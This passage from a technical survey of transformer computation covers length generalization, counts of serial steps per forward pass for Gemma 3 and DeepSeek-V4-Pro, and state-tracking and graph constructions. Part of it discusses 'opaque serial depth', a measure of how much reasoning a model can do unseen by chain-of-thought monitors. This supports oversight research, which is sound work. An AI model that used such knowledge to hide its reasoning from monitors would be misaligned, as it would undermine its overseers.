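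Advice can enter such a proof through the position encodings. In Svete and colleagues' constant-depth construction, each position's encoding specifies where the corresponding gate gets its inputs, so the encodings together contain the wiring of a whole circuit. For constant precision, their looped construction needs encodings that contain the results of divisions, which the network cannot compute. These encodings depend on position and length but not on the text, so they count as advice. Someone applying the theorem to a real model has to check whether the model's position encodings contain the same information.

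Svete and colleagues exclude fully nonuniform families because such families can decide the unary halting problem. Their finding that uniformity matters little applies only to families that a simple procedure can generate.

### Length generalization as evidence of one algorithm

Length generalization means that a network trained on short inputs also works on longer ones. Testing for it gives evidence about whether the network has learned a procedure for all lengths or a solution only for its training length, because only a general procedure should keep working on longer inputs.

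Liu and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 finite-state systems, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every system, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. One of the systems was the shuffles of five objects, for which constant-depth solutions at all lengths would imply TC0 = NC1. The networks had seen at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. But accuracy dropped sharply on longer parity strings.

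Accuracy on parity also fell for inputs of the original length whose number of ones was rare in the training data. One would expect this from a network that counts the ones and has memorised which counts are odd. Training with randomly shifted positions improved accuracy on longer inputs but didn't make it perfect. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, did not show these drops in accuracy.

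In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give a condition under which transformers must generalize to longer inputs. They consider an infinite sequence of transformers with growing context windows. The transformer with window n performs the task perfectly on inputs up to length n/2 and is close to the simplest that does so, by a specific measure of simplicity. If a single idealised transformer can perform the task at every length, using position only through repeating patterns and local neighbourhoods, then from some point on every transformer in the sequence is correct on its entire window.

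The proof works by elimination. The preference for simple networks leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, even though there are infinitely many networks. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length and is eliminated once the training inputs include that length. After finitely many steps, only correct algorithms remain. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also describes length generalization as the convergence of a sequence of transformers to one algorithm.

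Huang and colleagues use a small programming language called C-RASP to find out which tasks meet the condition. Its programs count the earlier positions that have a given property and compare the counts. A program for majority counts the a's and the b's and checks which count is larger. No C-RASP program computes parity, because comparing counts doesn't show whether a count is odd.

The researchers then trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Of 17 regular languages, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to longer inputs only on the 13. One of the four they failed on requires deciding whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b", which takes remembering only one symbol. All 17 languages lie in TC0, so nobody could have predicted the difference from membership in that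 class.

This agreement is good evidence that a single algorithm for all lengths is what matters, at least for small transformers trained from scratch with learned position encodings or none. The theorem assumes a perfect fit to the training data and doesn't establish how long the training inputs must be.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate such a length for C-RASP programs in general, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. They turn any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. The counts of different letters in the string represent the values of the variables. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient training length from the program's size, it would be possible to determine whether the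 equation has a solution by testing all strings up to that length. But no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

Yang and colleagues obtain a bound for transformers with fixed precision, which include all real ones. The bound is exponential in the size of the corresponding program, and in the worst case training requires a string of exponential length. If the bound were exactly 2^s for a program of size s, a program of size 20 would require about a million tokens. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* also derives bounds for multi-layer fixed-precision networks and concludes that C-RASP is too broad a class for such bounds. However, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that C-RASP closely tracks which tasks generalise.

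Success on somewhat longer inputs is therefore evidence of a common algorithm over the range tested, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm works at every length. Models that fail on longer inputs after training at one length may also succeed after training at another. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. After training on 30 digits, models could add 60-digit numbers. Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success on tasks that have a certain kind of algorithm. Addition has no such algorithm, but the theorem doesn't rule out success on it over a finite range.

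A model with a capped input has to generalize only up to the cap. But the cap is often much longer than most training examples of a given task, so a proof that suitable weights exist for inputs up to the cap doesn't show that the trained model has them.

### Polynomial size for a single network

Wording that suits a family of networks can fail for a single network, as one definition of network depth shows. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) want to measure how much serial computation a model can do without passing through readable text. They first define the depth of a network with S parameters as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size polynomial in S.

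Taking the smallest depth makes the result independent of how programmers implemented the network. The size limit excludes circuits that are just a table of all possible answers. For n inputs, such a table needs a depth of only about n, however long the original computation was, but its size is exponential in n.

A polynomial limit doesn't exclude any finite circuit when it is applied to a single network, because S is then one number and S^k exceeds the circuit's gate count if k is large enough. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 10^5,360,000 possible inputs of maximum length. A table with one row for each input would have roughly S^440,000 rows, and the definition, taken literally, allows even that.

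In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note that a polynomial limit has meaning only for a family of networks with ever more parameters. They regard specifying such a family as an unnecessary complication. Their definition instead allows at most 10^26 gates, each of which may compute any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one.

A pass over V4-Pro's full context window takes about 10^17 operations, not counting attention, so the network's own circuit is well under the cap. A lookup table with one gate for every possible input would exceed the cap once inputs were six tokens long.

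Sheffield and colleagues concede that 10^26 is somewhat arbitrary. They estimate that it is about a million times larger than current frontier models need, and they would raise it if necessary, for example to cover a large group of communicating agents. They consider a loose cap harmless because complexity theorists doubt that a moderate increase in size generally reduces the required depth by much. Fixing the exponent would also solve the problem. A limit of S² gates, for instance, would be about 2.6 × 10^24 for V4-Pro and would rise with the model's size.

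For current transformers, the change makes little practical difference. Both groups calculate upper bounds on depth from the network's own circuit, which satisfies either limit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds are in the thousands. A complete table would not lower the bounds, because V4-Pro and similar models have far more inputs than their circuits have steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this point and say that the size limit is meant for future architectures.

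A network might run a loop of 100,000 dependent steps on a 1,000-bit input. A table of all the answers would have a depth of about 1,000 and around 10^301 rows. Under the polynomial wording, this table could count as the network's circuit, and the network's depth would then be about 1,000 by definition, even though it runs 100,000 steps in sequence. The cap of 10^26 gates excludes the table.

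## Counting the serial steps in one forward pass

In any particular model, "constant depth" is a specific number of operations that must happen one after another. The number of layers is only a rough guide to this depth because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether a normalization should count as a separate layer, or whether an attention step is deeper than a single matrix multiplication. They therefore break the network down into simple gates and count the gates in the longest chain.

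### Why a layer is more than one step

Most of a transformer's computation is adding up long lists of numbers. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and attention adds up contributions from many positions. If a gate can add only two numbers, the circuit can add k numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, like the parity circuit of logarithmic depth. This takes log₂ k steps, rounded up, which is the minimum because a result can depend on at most 2^t inputs after t steps. A sum over a width of 16,384 takes 14 steps, and a sum over a million positions takes 20.

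With two-input gates, the circuit depth of a forward pass with L layers, T tokens and width D is O(L(log T + log D)), which grows slowly with the length of the input. The circuits in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem avoid this growth because their gates may take any number of inputs.

### The counting procedure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate, and each gate counts as one step. The first kind applies an operation such as addition, multiplication or maximum to two numbers. The second applies a function to one number, such as a square root, an exponential or the rule that sets negative numbers to zero. The function may have several pieces, as long as each piece is smooth enough to have a power series.

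The procedure for calculating opaque serial depth starts at an output and works backwards, stopping wherever it reaches text that people can read. The depth of each operation is its own number of steps plus the largest depth among the operations that feed into it. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass at the maximum input length.

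Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), which makes 4.
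- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 9, although most people would say that this network has two or three layers.

### Counts for Gemma 3

The same method works for Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, so a sum over the width takes 11 steps. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only a window of 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. Of those, 68 come from four normalizations, one before and one after both attention and the feed-forward network. Each normalization has to add up the squares of all 1,152 numbers before it can rescale any of them.

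The other four layers attend to the whole input and take 151 + 2·log₂ T steps each. The logarithm is doubled because the layer computes two sums in sequence, first the softmax denominator and then the weighted average. The embedding, the last normalization and the output step add 48 steps in total. The full count is 4370 + 8·log₂ T, or 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. The larger models have a maximum of 128,000 tokens.

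| Model | Layers | Formula | Count by hand | Count by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the largest model, doubling the input adds 20 steps. Going from a thousand tokens to 128,000 adds 140, or about 1%.

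The last column comes from a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released. It counts the steps from a network's code in a few seconds, while a careful count by hand can take hours. Its counts are about 28% higher than those made by hand because it follows the operations as the programmers wrote them. For example, if the code adds a constant after a long sum, the program counts an extra step, whereas a person would include the constant in the sum.

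The researchers also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, the same type as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model had 91 billion weights, 11 billion of them active, and its count was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth. But this model had only 28 layers and they evaluated it at 512 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

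### A formula for ordinary transformers

Sheffield and colleagues, who wrote their paper at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give an approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, width d and an input of S tokens:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole input, that each attention head uses vectors of about 128 numbers, and that the inner layer of the feed-forward step is four times as wide as the residual stream.

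These assumptions explain most of the terms. Each layer has three sums over the width d, which take log₂ d steps each. They produce the queries, keys and values, combine the outputs of the heads, and start the feed-forward step. A fourth sum, over the wider inner layer, takes log₂ d + 2 steps. Comparing a query with a key means adding 128 products, which takes 7 steps. The weighted average over positions takes log₂ S steps, and everything else takes about 8. The constant 17 is the sum of the 2, the 7 and the 8.

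For a model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and an input of a million tokens, the formula gives

100 · (4·14 + 20 + 17) = 9,300.

For a thousand tokens it gives

100 · (4·14 + 10 + 17) = 8,300.

An input a thousand times longer therefore makes the computation only 12% deeper. In a model with a width of 4,000, going from one token to a billion less than doubles the depth. Many current models also use sparse attention, in which each position attends to only some of the others, so depth depends even less on length. The number of layers matters far more, since doubling it doubles the depth.

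### Depth in open models

Sheffield and colleagues applied their method to models with downloadable weights. Every one that writes a chain of thought had a depth of 17,000 or less. They don't know the depths of closed models but would be surprised if any exceeded twice that figure. Among the open models, depth closely follows the number of layers.

Depth has also grown slowly. It is roughly proportional to the number of active weights raised to the power 0.26, so a model with ten times as many active weights is typically about 1.8 times as deep. If training compute continues to grow fivefold a year and active weights grow with its square root, depth would increase by a factor of about 1.22 a year and double every three to four years. This projection applies only to ordinary transformers, since looped and latent-reasoning models can increase depth much faster.

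### Upper bounds and the choice of gates

All these figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a network is generally intractable. The bounds can be loose. The network with a count of 9, for example, has a true depth of 1. It maps one number to another, and its graph consists of straight-line pieces because its units only multiply, add and set negative values to zero. The rules allow any function of this kind as a single gate.

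For real models the choice of gates matters a great deal. With their more permissive gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, Sheffield and colleagues count 1,954 steps for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490. They save steps in three ways:

- Two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, so the first gate in a sum can combine four numbers instead of two.
- One gate can multiply by fixed weights and add the results, which would otherwise take separate steps.
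- The circuit works out normalization factors while the next matrix multiplication is already running, and applies them afterwards.

As a result, a layer with a 512-token window takes 73 steps instead of 169. The approximate formula gives 1,976 steps for the whole model, close to the detailed count.

Counts from different methods are therefore not comparable. The 9,300 steps for a model with 100 layers is lower than the 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, but the approximate formula gives 5,332 for Gemma. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports 21,235 steps for Gemma 4 26B A4B at 256k tokens. That count doesn't contradict the maximum of 17,000 among open models, because it comes from the automatic program, which uses stricter gates.

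For this reason, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both depths measured the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist has made a similar comparison, saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Since GPT-4's design is secret, outsiders can't convert this into a number of steps.

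Adding two 32-bit whole numbers counts as one step, but it takes at least six levels of two-input logic gates, because the leading bit of the result can depend on all 64 input bits. The number of serial steps would be several times higher if we counted levels of Boolean gates instead.

The count also depends on which intermediate results we treat as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a whole block of text in up to 48 rounds, has a depth of 608,016 if we treat its intermediate states as opaque and 23,571 if we treat them as readable.

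### Steps and useful reasoning

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high count of serial steps, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure called Sinkhorn-Knopp, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a small table until they sum to the required values. Each run adds 100 steps, so the total is 100 · 2 · 61 = 12,200, more than twice the 5,429 that the approximate formula gives for the whole model. But each run processes only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any interesting reasoning. Ignoring these runs makes the longest remaining path 25% shorter. That reduction is much less than 12,200 steps, which suggests that other long chains run in parallel with them.

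The same definition can also make a long computation look short. Applying SHA-1 500 times to an eight-character string takes 40,000 sequential rounds. But the string has only 64 bits, which fit into one gate as two 32-bit values, and the result is five 32-bit values. Five gates in parallel could therefore compute the whole chain in one step. The 16 numbers in DeepSeek's table have 512 bits, too many for one gate, so the rescaling counts in full.

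Gates that accept two 256-bit values would reduce each Sinkhorn-Knopp run to one step. Sheffield and colleagues consider this option but note that the definition would then have to treat the weights as inputs. Otherwise a single gate could absorb an entire trained component with few inputs and outputs. A larger table would cause the same problem again. They suggest that a better measure might weight each chain by how much computation it contains.

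The researchers find Kimi-K3, another open model with a high count, harder to judge. Part of its attention updates a stored state one token at a time. A parallel method can compute the same result at moderate depth, so the count is much lower than the number of tokens but still higher than for an ordinary transformer of that size. They think the extra depth could allow some more hidden reasoning, though probably less than the same depth from additional layers would.

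Even in an ordinary transformer, most of the steps are additions. In the example with 100 layers and a million tokens, additions account for about 85 of the 93 steps in each layer. Training can change the weights in a sum, but it can't turn the 14 levels of an addition into 14 successive decisions. An algorithm that needs a full layer for each dependent update can therefore make only 100 such updates in this network's 9,300 steps.

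## Finding the input length that a given depth can handle

A chain of dependent updates doesn't always need one layer per update. If the updates must stay in order but can be grouped in any way without changing the result, a network can merge neighbours in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of updates, so a million updates take about 20 rounds. A model with 100 layers could therefore use five layers for each round and process a million updates in one forward pass.

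Algorithms of logarithmic depth can thus fit in a "constant-depth" model, but the length they can handle depends on the constants that big-O notation drops. Suppose each round takes a layers and doubles the length covered, and all other work takes b layers. A model with L layers can then handle inputs of up to

n = 2^⌊(L − b)/a⌋

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 layers and b = 0, this is about 10^30 tokens for a = 1, about 34 million for a = 4 and only 1,024 for a = 10.

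Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* works out a and b for state tracking and graph connectivity, two problems that probably lie outside TC0. Some other problems, such as circuit evaluation, have no known algorithm of logarithmic depth.

### Composing updates in pairs

Suppose a ball lies under the first of three cups in a row. Update A swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, and update B swaps the cups in positions 2 and 3. After each update in the sequence A B B A A B A B, the ball is in position 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2, respectively.

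The pairwise method works out what each group of updates would do to a ball under any of the cups, rather than following the ball. Three digits can record this. Update A's record is 213, which means that a ball under cup 1 moves to cup 2, a ball under cup 2 moves to cup 1, and a ball under cup 3 stays there. Update B's record is 132. If A comes first and B second, a ball under cup 1 moves to cup 2 and then to cup 3, so the first digit of the combined record is 3.

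| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Start | 213, 132, 132, 213, 213, 132, 213, 132 |
| After round 1 | 312, 231, 312, 312 |
| After round 2 | 123, 231 |
| After round 3 | 231 |

The first digit of the last record shows that a ball starting under cup 1 ends under cup 2. Eight updates took three rounds, and a million would take 20. The same method works for any system with finitely many states. Five cups have 120 possible records instead of six, but the number of rounds is the same.

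In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each position starts with the record for its own update. After r rounds, every 2^r-th position holds the record for the last 2^r updates, and the other positions have dropped out. In each round, the remaining positions use attention to fetch the record of the nearest remaining position before them. A feed-forward step then looks up the combined record in a table. The proof allows four layers per round, partly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and old values stay there until the network clears them.

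When the number of updates is not a power of two, an end marker collects the leftover records. With 11 updates, it first takes the record of the last update, then the record of the two before it, and finally the record of the first eight.

The whole construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n updates at one token each.

| Layers | Rounds that fit | Longest input in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 64 |
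| 61 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 80 | 18 | 262,144 |
| 100 | 23 | 8,388,608 |
| 126 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

Each doubling of the input length takes four more layers. The construction needs 85 layers for an input of 1,048,576 tokens, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61, could run it on only a small part of its context window.

The paper's introduction gives slightly different lengths, 107 tokens for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80. These figures come from solving 4·log₂ n + 5 = 32 or 80 without rounding the logarithm up. But 107 updates take seven rounds, which need 33 layers rather than 32. The formal corollary is too conservative and guarantees only about 54 and 220,000 tokens.

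All these lengths are for a network with different weights in each layer. The uniform version, which repeats one block of layers, needs 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers, so 100 layers can handle only 2,048 tokens.

The number of states affects the width a model needs, but not the depth. A simple way to store a record for k states is a k-by-k grid of 0s and 1s. The feed-forward step can then combine two records using k³ units, one for each choice of starting, middle and final state. A model with a width of 7,168 and an inner layer four times as wide has 28,672 such units, enough for 30 states. More compact layouts may exist, but none could fit an arbitrary record for 10,000 states into one position of V4-Pro. Such a record contains about 133,000 bits, and V4-Pro holds 114,688 bits per position in bf16.

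### Fewer layers per round

One proof needs four layers per round, but a network might manage with fewer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes an algorithm that uses one layer per round. After layer r, each position holds the combined record of the last 2^r updates. The next layer combines that record with the one stored 2^r positions earlier. No position drops out, so the network obtains the state after every update, not only the last. Because each layer doubles the number of updates a record covers, a million updates would take 20 layers.

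The researchers trained several small language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need 33 layers for 100 shuffles. The researchers' main model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers, but the trained models solved sequences up to about their training length. Accuracy dropped steeply on longer sequences.

To find out which algorithm the models had learned, the researchers changed the first shuffle in each sequence. They then restored the original internal values for the beginning of the sequence, one layer at a time, and checked whether the correct answer returned. The stretch at the beginning that no longer affected the final prediction grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the span covered by a record. Simple classifiers trained on the internal values could also identify the final state for exponentially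 longer sequences at deeper layers. Some models first computed whether the total shuffle was even or odd, then found the rest in a similar doubling pattern. The researchers found no evidence that models applied the updates one by one.

These patterns are consistent with pairwise merging but do not prove that the models use exactly this algorithm. They do show that the lengths in the table are not upper limits for a model with a given number of layers.

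### Doubling paths in a graph

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for graph connectivity also uses doubling. Once the network has computed which nodes can reach which others within four steps, it can find all pairs connected within eight. Node i reaches node j within eight steps if i reaches some node k within four and k reaches j within four. On a one-way chain of nine nodes, the network starts with the eight direct links. It finds all connections of up to two steps in the first round, up to four in the second, and up to eight in the third, which includes the connection from the first node to the ninth.

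The input lists the graph's links as a table of n² tokens, one for each ordered pair of nodes. After these come n³ padding tokens, one for each possible triple (i, k, j), and then the numbers of the two nodes in question, written in unary. Each round takes two layers:

- In the first layer, the padding token for (i, k, j) reads the table entries for (i, k) and (k, j) and stores a 1 if both are 1.
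- In the second layer, the table entry for (i, j) averages the n padding tokens that have the same i and j. If the average is at least 1/n, some middle node works and the entry becomes 1.

Another 17 layers come before the first round. One computes the size of the graph, 15 compute which pair or triple each token represents, and one fills in the direct links. The 15 layers use the division routine that Merrill and Sabharwal developed for uniform state tracking. A final layer after the last round reads off the answer, so the total is 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n nodes.

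| Layers | Rounds that fit | Nodes that the depth allows | Tokens needed for that many nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 61 | 21 | 2.1 million | 9 × 10^18 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 10^28 |
| 100 | 41 | 2.2 trillion | 10^37 |
| 126 | 54 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^48 |

With a context window of a million tokens, the construction can handle graphs of up to 99 nodes. This requires 32 layers, and adding more doesn't raise the limit, because a larger graph wouldn't fit in the window. A graph with 99 nodes takes 99² + 99³ = 980,100 tokens, plus up to 198 for the two node numbers, while one with 100 nodes takes more than a million. The paper's introduction gives limits of 128 nodes for 32 layers and 2.1 billion for 80, and concludes that the limits at 80 layers are practically unbounded, but that holds only if one ignores the padding, as the last column shows.

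V4-Pro's slightly larger window fits 101 nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal use two Llama 3.1 models as their examples for 32 and 80 layers. Both have a limit of 128k tokens, which is enough for 50 nodes.

### Connectivity without the padding

The padding comes from this construction rather than the problem itself. Without it, a million tokens could hold the full table of links for 1,000 nodes. Other constructions use fewer tokens but more width.

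*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses one position per node, and the vector at each position contains that node's row of the link table. If A is the whole table, with a 1 for every node's connection to itself, then the entry for nodes i and j in the matrix power A^k is positive exactly when a path of at most k steps connects them. Attention multiplies matrices twice, first to compare queries with keys and again to combine the values. One layer can therefore turn A into A³ and triple the path length, so L layers can cover paths of up to 3^L steps. The paper also proves that 3^L is the limit for such a network if its weights are not negative. For any choice of such weights, the network fails on some graph with a path of 3^L + 1 steps.

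The longest path needed in a graph of 99 nodes has 98 steps, so five layers are enough. The vectors double in length with each layer and reach 2^6 · 99 = 6,336 numbers, which is within V4-Pro's width of 7,168. The input has 99 positions instead of 980,000. But for a graph of 500 nodes, the network would need six layers and a width of 64,000.

This is also a simplified transformer, with no softmax or feed-forward steps, and it appends each layer's output to the vector instead of adding it. Its attention compares whole vectors, while the heads in current models usually compare about 128 numbers. The result covers only graphs whose links run both ways. Whether training finds the right weights depends on which graphs are in the training data.

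*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) describes a transformer that finds all connected parts of a graph in O(log D) layers, where D is the longest distance between two connected nodes. Its input is a list of the graph's links, with two tokens per link and no padding. The paper constructs the transformer by translating an algorithm for a network of computers that exchange messages in rounds. Each position acts as a computer, and attention delivers the messages.

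The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't calculate a graph size for 61 or 100 layers. The width can grow as slowly as any small positive power of the input length, but in the proof, a layer needs a width on the order of s⁴·log₂ N for each of N tokens to send and receive up to s messages of one number each. With a million tokens and a hidden constant of 1, four messages require a width of 5,120 and five require 12,500, so V4-Pro would have room for only four. The construction also lets each position compute any function of its own vector in a single step.

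None of the three constructions establishes whether a model with V4-Pro's width and window can solve connectivity on thousands of nodes in one pass.

### The idealizations

Merrill and Sabharwal's networks differ from deployed models in three ways.

- **Hard attention.** The proofs use the idealised attention that gives weight only to the best-scoring positions, whereas softmax always gives some weight to every position.
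- **Masked normalization.** The network can select a few entries of a vector and normalize only those. An ordinary layer normalizes the whole vector, so the scale of each value it reads depends on all the others. This does less harm if the stored values are only −1, 0 and 1, because rescaling does not change their signs.
- **Unmasked heads.** The connectivity construction needs some heads that can read later positions, since the table comes before the padding tokens but has to collect results from them. Models that generate text have no such heads.

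One could avoid unmasked heads by adding new table entries and padding tokens for each round, after the old ones. This takes about 6n³ + 7n² tokens for graphs of 33 to 64 nodes, so a million-token window would fit a graph of 54 nodes instead of 99.

Softmax has trouble approximating the construction's hard attention on long inputs. For softmax to put less than 1% of its weight on the wrong positions out of a million, the right position's score must exceed every other score by about 18.4, the natural logarithm of 10^8. In the construction, the vector for position i is (i, 1, −i, −1) divided by √(i² + 1). A query for position i scores highest at position i, but its score at the next position is only about 1/i⁴ lower. Near position one million, that difference is about 10^−24. Distinguishing the two scores would take about 80 significant binary digits, but fp32 has 24, which is enough to distinguish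 at best the first 60 or so positions from their neighbours.

This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the precision to be any fixed multiple of log n bits. For a million tokens, 80 bits is about 4·log₂ n. A designer who knows the maximum length can also use a better encoding. Twenty entries of +1 or −1 can encode any of 1,048,576 positions in binary. The dot product of two such vectors is 20 if the positions are equal and at most 18 if they differ. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the difference at least 20, which is enough for softmax to pick out the matching position, and even bf16 can represent these numbers exactly.

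Svete and colleagues proved more generally that softmax attention can exactly reproduce the output of hard attention if the precision grows with log n and the sharpness of the softmax can depend on the input length. A model with a capped input length can use a single sharpness, chosen for the maximum length. Hard attention is therefore a reasonable simplification for such a model, provided that the position encodings make the required differences large enough.

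### Training on shuffles of five objects

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on a state-tracking task to see how the input length they can handle depends on depth and width. The task uses the group A5, which consists of the 60 shuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Each token is one of these shuffles, and at each token the transformer must output the combined result of all shuffles so far. A5 is the smallest group for which state tracking is NC1-complete.

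The paper's main text describes training on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, although its appendix gives maximum lengths of 128 or 512. The networks could not learn long sequences directly, so the researchers started with sequences of two tokens and repeatedly doubled the length. They ran one series of experiments with depths from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and another with widths from 128 to 1,024 at a depth of 6.

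For each network, the researchers recorded the last position n at which it still gave the right answer at least 95% of the time. They ran each setting between three and eight times and used only the best run. For depth d and width w, they fitted these two lines:

d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n = 7.2·log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

An r² of 1 would mean that all the points lie exactly on the line. According to the fits, adding 4.8 layers doubles the length that a network can handle, but doubling its width adds only about seven tokens. The 4.8 layers are close to the four layers per round in the construction with separate weights. Where the two fits overlap, at 6 layers and a width of 512, both give about 23 tokens.

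### Applying the fits to real model sizes

The next table compares the depth fit with the lengths the construction covers. The middle column's values for 32 or more layers are extrapolated, because the deepest trained network had 24 layers.

| Layers | Length from the depth fit | Length from the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 1 |
| 24 | 313 | 16 |
| 32 | 995 | 64 |
| 61 | 65,536 | 16,384 |
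| 80 | 1.02 million | 262,144 |
| 100 | 18 million | 8.4 million |
| 126 | 780 million | 1.07 billion |

In the tested range, the trained networks handled far longer inputs than the construction does at the same depth. But the fitted line rises more slowly, and the construction overtakes it at about 109 layers and 67 million tokens.

According to the fit, a six-layer network could handle 50 tokens at V4-Pro's width of 7,168 and 59 tokens at a width of 16,384. To track 1,000 updates, it would need a width of about 4 × 10^43, and to track a million, a width with about 41,800 digits. These numbers are extrapolated from only four widths, but they illustrate why adding width is a poor substitute for adding layers on this task.

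There are several reasons not to treat the depth fit as a forecast. No sequence in the experiment was longer than 1,024 tokens, or 512 if the appendix is right, and a million tokens is at least ten doublings beyond that. The fitted line also cannot be exact for very shallow networks, because it implies that a network with no layers can handle about ten tokens. The 95% criterion allows errors that the constructions don't make.

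Other experiments deviate from the line in both directions. The line gives 55 tokens for 12 layers, but Li and colleagues' 12-layer model, trained on shuffles of five objects, handled about 100. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), an ordinary transformer trained on up to 16 shuffles of five objects solved only sequences of up to six, even with eight times the training budget. According to the line, even a single layer should handle 11. From 12 shuffles on, the transformer's answers were no better than chance. It did not train on gradually longer sequences as Merrill and Sabharwal's networks did, and its task included all 120 arrangements. So the length a trained network can handle depends heavily on the training method, not only on the number of layers.

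## Estimating how much search, lookahead and simulation fit in one pass

Tracking the state of a system mainly uses a network's depth. Searching through possible moves also takes many operations and requires storing many intermediate results. A task fits in one forward pass only if it stays within three limits: the total number of operations, the number of steps that can depend on one another, and the number of values the network can hold at once.

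A model that uses all of its 100 billion weights for every token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or about two per weight. A standard layer of width d has about 12d² weights, 4d² for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward step. The 100 billion weights can therefore form a wide network with few layers or a narrower one with more.

| | Wide model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 |
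| Layers | 31 | 100 |
| Width | 16,384 | about 9,100 |
| Feed-forward units per layer | 65,536 | about 36,500 |

### A game tree with 30 moves per position

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a network examines every possible sequence of moves, counting each player's turn as one move, and spends 10^5 operations judging each final position, or leaf.

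| Moves ahead | Leaves | Operations | Compared with 2 × 10^11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,000 | 2.7 × 10^9 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 810,000 | 8.1 × 10^10 | 41% |
| 5 | 24.3 million | 2.4 × 10^12 | 12 times as many |
| 6 | 729 million | 7.3 × 10^13 | 365 times as many |

By operation count, a search of at most four moves fits in one pass, but its 810,000 leaves are too many to hold at once. If each leaf takes one feed-forward unit, a layer of the wide model has room for the leaves that follow from two of the 30 first moves, so the network needs 15 of its 31 layers just to evaluate them all. It also can't store all the results for later layers, because the 16,384 numbers that pass between layers hold 262,144 bits at 16 bits each, which is less than one bit per leaf.

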